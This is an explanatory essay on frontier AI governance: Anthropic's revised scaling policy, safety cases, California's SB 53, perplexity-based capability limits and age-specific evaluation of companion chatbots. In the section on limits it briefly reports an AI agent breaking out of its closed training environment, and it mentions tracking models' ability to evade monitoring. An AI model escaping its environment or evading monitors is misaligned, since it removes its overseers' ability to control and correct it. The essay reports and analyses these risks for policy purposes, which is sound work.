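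Anthropic gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards alone. It cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security against theft by governments "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

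The argument about competitors has some force. If five companies each create a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, the total chance is about 4.9%. If one pauses, the total falls only to 3.9%, and it falls by less if that company's customers and researchers move to the others. The company bears nearly all the losses from pausing, while everybody shares the benefit. But each of the five companies can make the same argument, so it supports a law binding all of them more than it supports any one of them continuing.

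Williams and Freund likewise argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies. Outsiders still depend mostly on Anthropic's account of itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless.

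Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. The new reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally. An honest report is probably better than a promise the company would not keep. But it does not replace the pause, because a company can now report that a risk is unacceptable and still release the model.

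### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. An AI developer would start with a claim, for example that releasing a model publicly will not significantly raise the risk of a biological attack, and break it into smaller claims that evidence can support.

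The simplest argument for releasing a model is that it lacks the knowledge needed for an attack. If the model has that knowledge, the developer must argue that its safeguards are good enough. That argument might depend on three claims: that the classifiers catch nearly all dangerous requests, that users cannot get around them, and that thieves cannot steal the model. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 86%. A false claim would not necessarily lead to an attack, but the developer could no longer rely on the argument.

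A safety case makes gaps in the evidence easier to see than a list of test scores does. For example, the maker of a children's companion chatbot would have to claim that months of use do not harm children's friendships, and would currently have no good study to cite.

In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 of the policy drops that promise and recommends that all developers provide a "strong argument" at a higher threshold, when a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

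The value of a safety case depends on who checks it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had been finished the year before. An official inquiry found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. A developer that writes and approves its own safety case could easily make the same mistake. An outside reviewer with the power to reject the safety case would make this less likely, but few people who haven't worked for the companies that build frontier models understand the models well enough to review them.

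### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, made some of these voluntary practices compulsory. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

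SB 53 does not set an acceptable level of risk or let the state block a release. The developer writes the framework and can change it if it proves too strict, but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change. Like Adam's Law, SB 53 produces evidence but does not specify which findings should keep a product off the market.

The law also defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides would probably not meet this definition. The definition suits biological attacks but excludes the way companion chatbots are most likely to cause widespread harm. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) proposes that regulators add up minor signals, as epidemiologists do, to detect harms that accumulate slowly.

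New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI rules also require frontier developers to publish risk frameworks. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing SB 53 and similar state laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. National rules would help with the problem of competitors only if they required safeguards as well as documents.

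### Proposals to limit capabilities

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a coordinated slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a three-part plan for slowing development through regulation.

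Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks why the head of the company winning the race should design the rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some safety experts think Amodei's plan is too weak to prevent dangerous progress, and that two members of Congress want to ban superintelligent AI.

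On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had sufficient safeguards, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

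The proposal resembles pre-market approval, but without a regulator. It does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh. Constantin reports that in September OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of its closed training environment. But pausing after an incident does not show that a company would stop at a limit before an incident happened.

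Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model always gave the correct next word a 10% probability, its perplexity would be 10. At 20% it would be 5, so a lower number means better prediction. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

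Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but sees three drawbacks in relying on loss alone. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") gives the details:

- **Later training:** reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, can greatly improve it without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.
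- **Gaming:** a company could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker.
- **Incentives:** companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended.

Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how companies could game such a limit. A model that never used the letter Z would give some correct words a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place,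 then advance very quickly once it was relaxed. They still support a limit with an independent judge, because it would gain time and companies could improve it later. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case.

That is a reasonable case for limiting frontier development, but a limit would do little to protect children. The chatbot that Sewell Setzer used was much less capable than today's frontier models. Whether a companion chatbot harms a child depends more on how its maker designs it and who uses it than on how well it predicts text.

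### Evaluation by stage of life

Williams and Scurrell argue that developers test frontier models as if every user were a typical adult. They identify five things that affect how easily a system's behaviour turns into harm: how well users understand what the system is, how easily they can stop using it, whether they are still learning a skill that it performs for them, how much power they have to act on its answers, and how likely the system is to replace human company. They then ask which of these raise the risk at each age.

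| Stage | Main sources of risk | Examples of what to measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Misunderstanding the system; skills still forming | Beliefs about whether it is alive; unsafe instructions |
| 8–12 | The same, plus loss of human company | Use of AI for basic schoolwork |
| 13–17 | Difficulty stopping; skills still forming; loss of human company | Time taken to end a chat; response to distress |
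| 18–25 | Professional skills still forming; growing authority | Performance without AI |
| 26–64 | Authority to act on errors | How often users challenge a wrong answer |
| 65 and over | All of them except skills still forming | Response to persuasion; contact with other people |

The table lists more sources of risk in later life than in any other stage, yet most age-specific rules protect children. It also shows why the same error can matter more when an adult relies on it. An invented court ruling does little harm in a pupil's essay, but it can damage a client's case if a lawyer cites it.

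Evaluators independent of the developer would first run automated tests with different kinds of simulated users. Experts in child development or ageing would then investigate any problems found. After release, monitors would compare users with others their age, because a sudden increase in time spent chatting might be harmless in an adult but a sign of dependence in a teenager.

The proposal improves on using a single average, but Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that their categories are hypotheses. They say nobody has properly tested whether AI harms people who are still learning the skill it takes over, although the Turkish mathematics trial comes close. Age is also a crude guide, since a healthy 75-year-old may need less protection than a 40-year-old in crisis.

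A bigger weakness is that the proposed measure of success doesn't depend on test results. Evaluators would report the share of risks in the table for which they had a test, a baseline and an alarm threshold. The full version has 15 pairings of a stage with a source of risk, so an evaluator who covered 12 could report 80% coverage even if the chatbot failed every test. Williams and Scurrell leave others to set the thresholds.

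### Can one release meet several thresholds?

The same model can face different thresholds for different groups of users when the users are the people at risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that long-term memory does lasting harm. A regulator might consider a missed harm twice as bad as a false alarm for adults, but 20 times as bad for 13-year-olds. The highest acceptable chance of harm would be about 33% for adults and 5% for 13-year-olds, so the company could offer memory to adults and switch it off for 13-year-olds. It would need a reasonably accurate age check and would have to confirm that the restricted version worked.

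The age instruction in the SAFE-Teen tests did not help chatbots detect indirect signs of suicide risk, so a teenage mode would also need a model, or a separate safeguard, that can detect them.

Age checks do not identify adults who have dementia or become suicidal. Asking everyone for medical records would be intrusive and would still miss many vulnerable adults. Crisis detection and honesty about being a machine therefore need to work for all users, including adults who don't want them. Stricter limits on companionship could apply only to children, because adults would lose more from them.

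When the likely victim is someone other than the user, the developer has to consider the most dangerous person who can get access. A model that could help with a biological attack is not safe to release just because most of its users are students. The developer can still give some people more access than others. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, has offered powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small number of security organisations, which can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

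None of these arrangements works reliably for a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads it can remove the age check, crisis safeguards and classifiers. Such a release would have to meet the strictest threshold that applies to anyone who might use the model or be harmed by its users.
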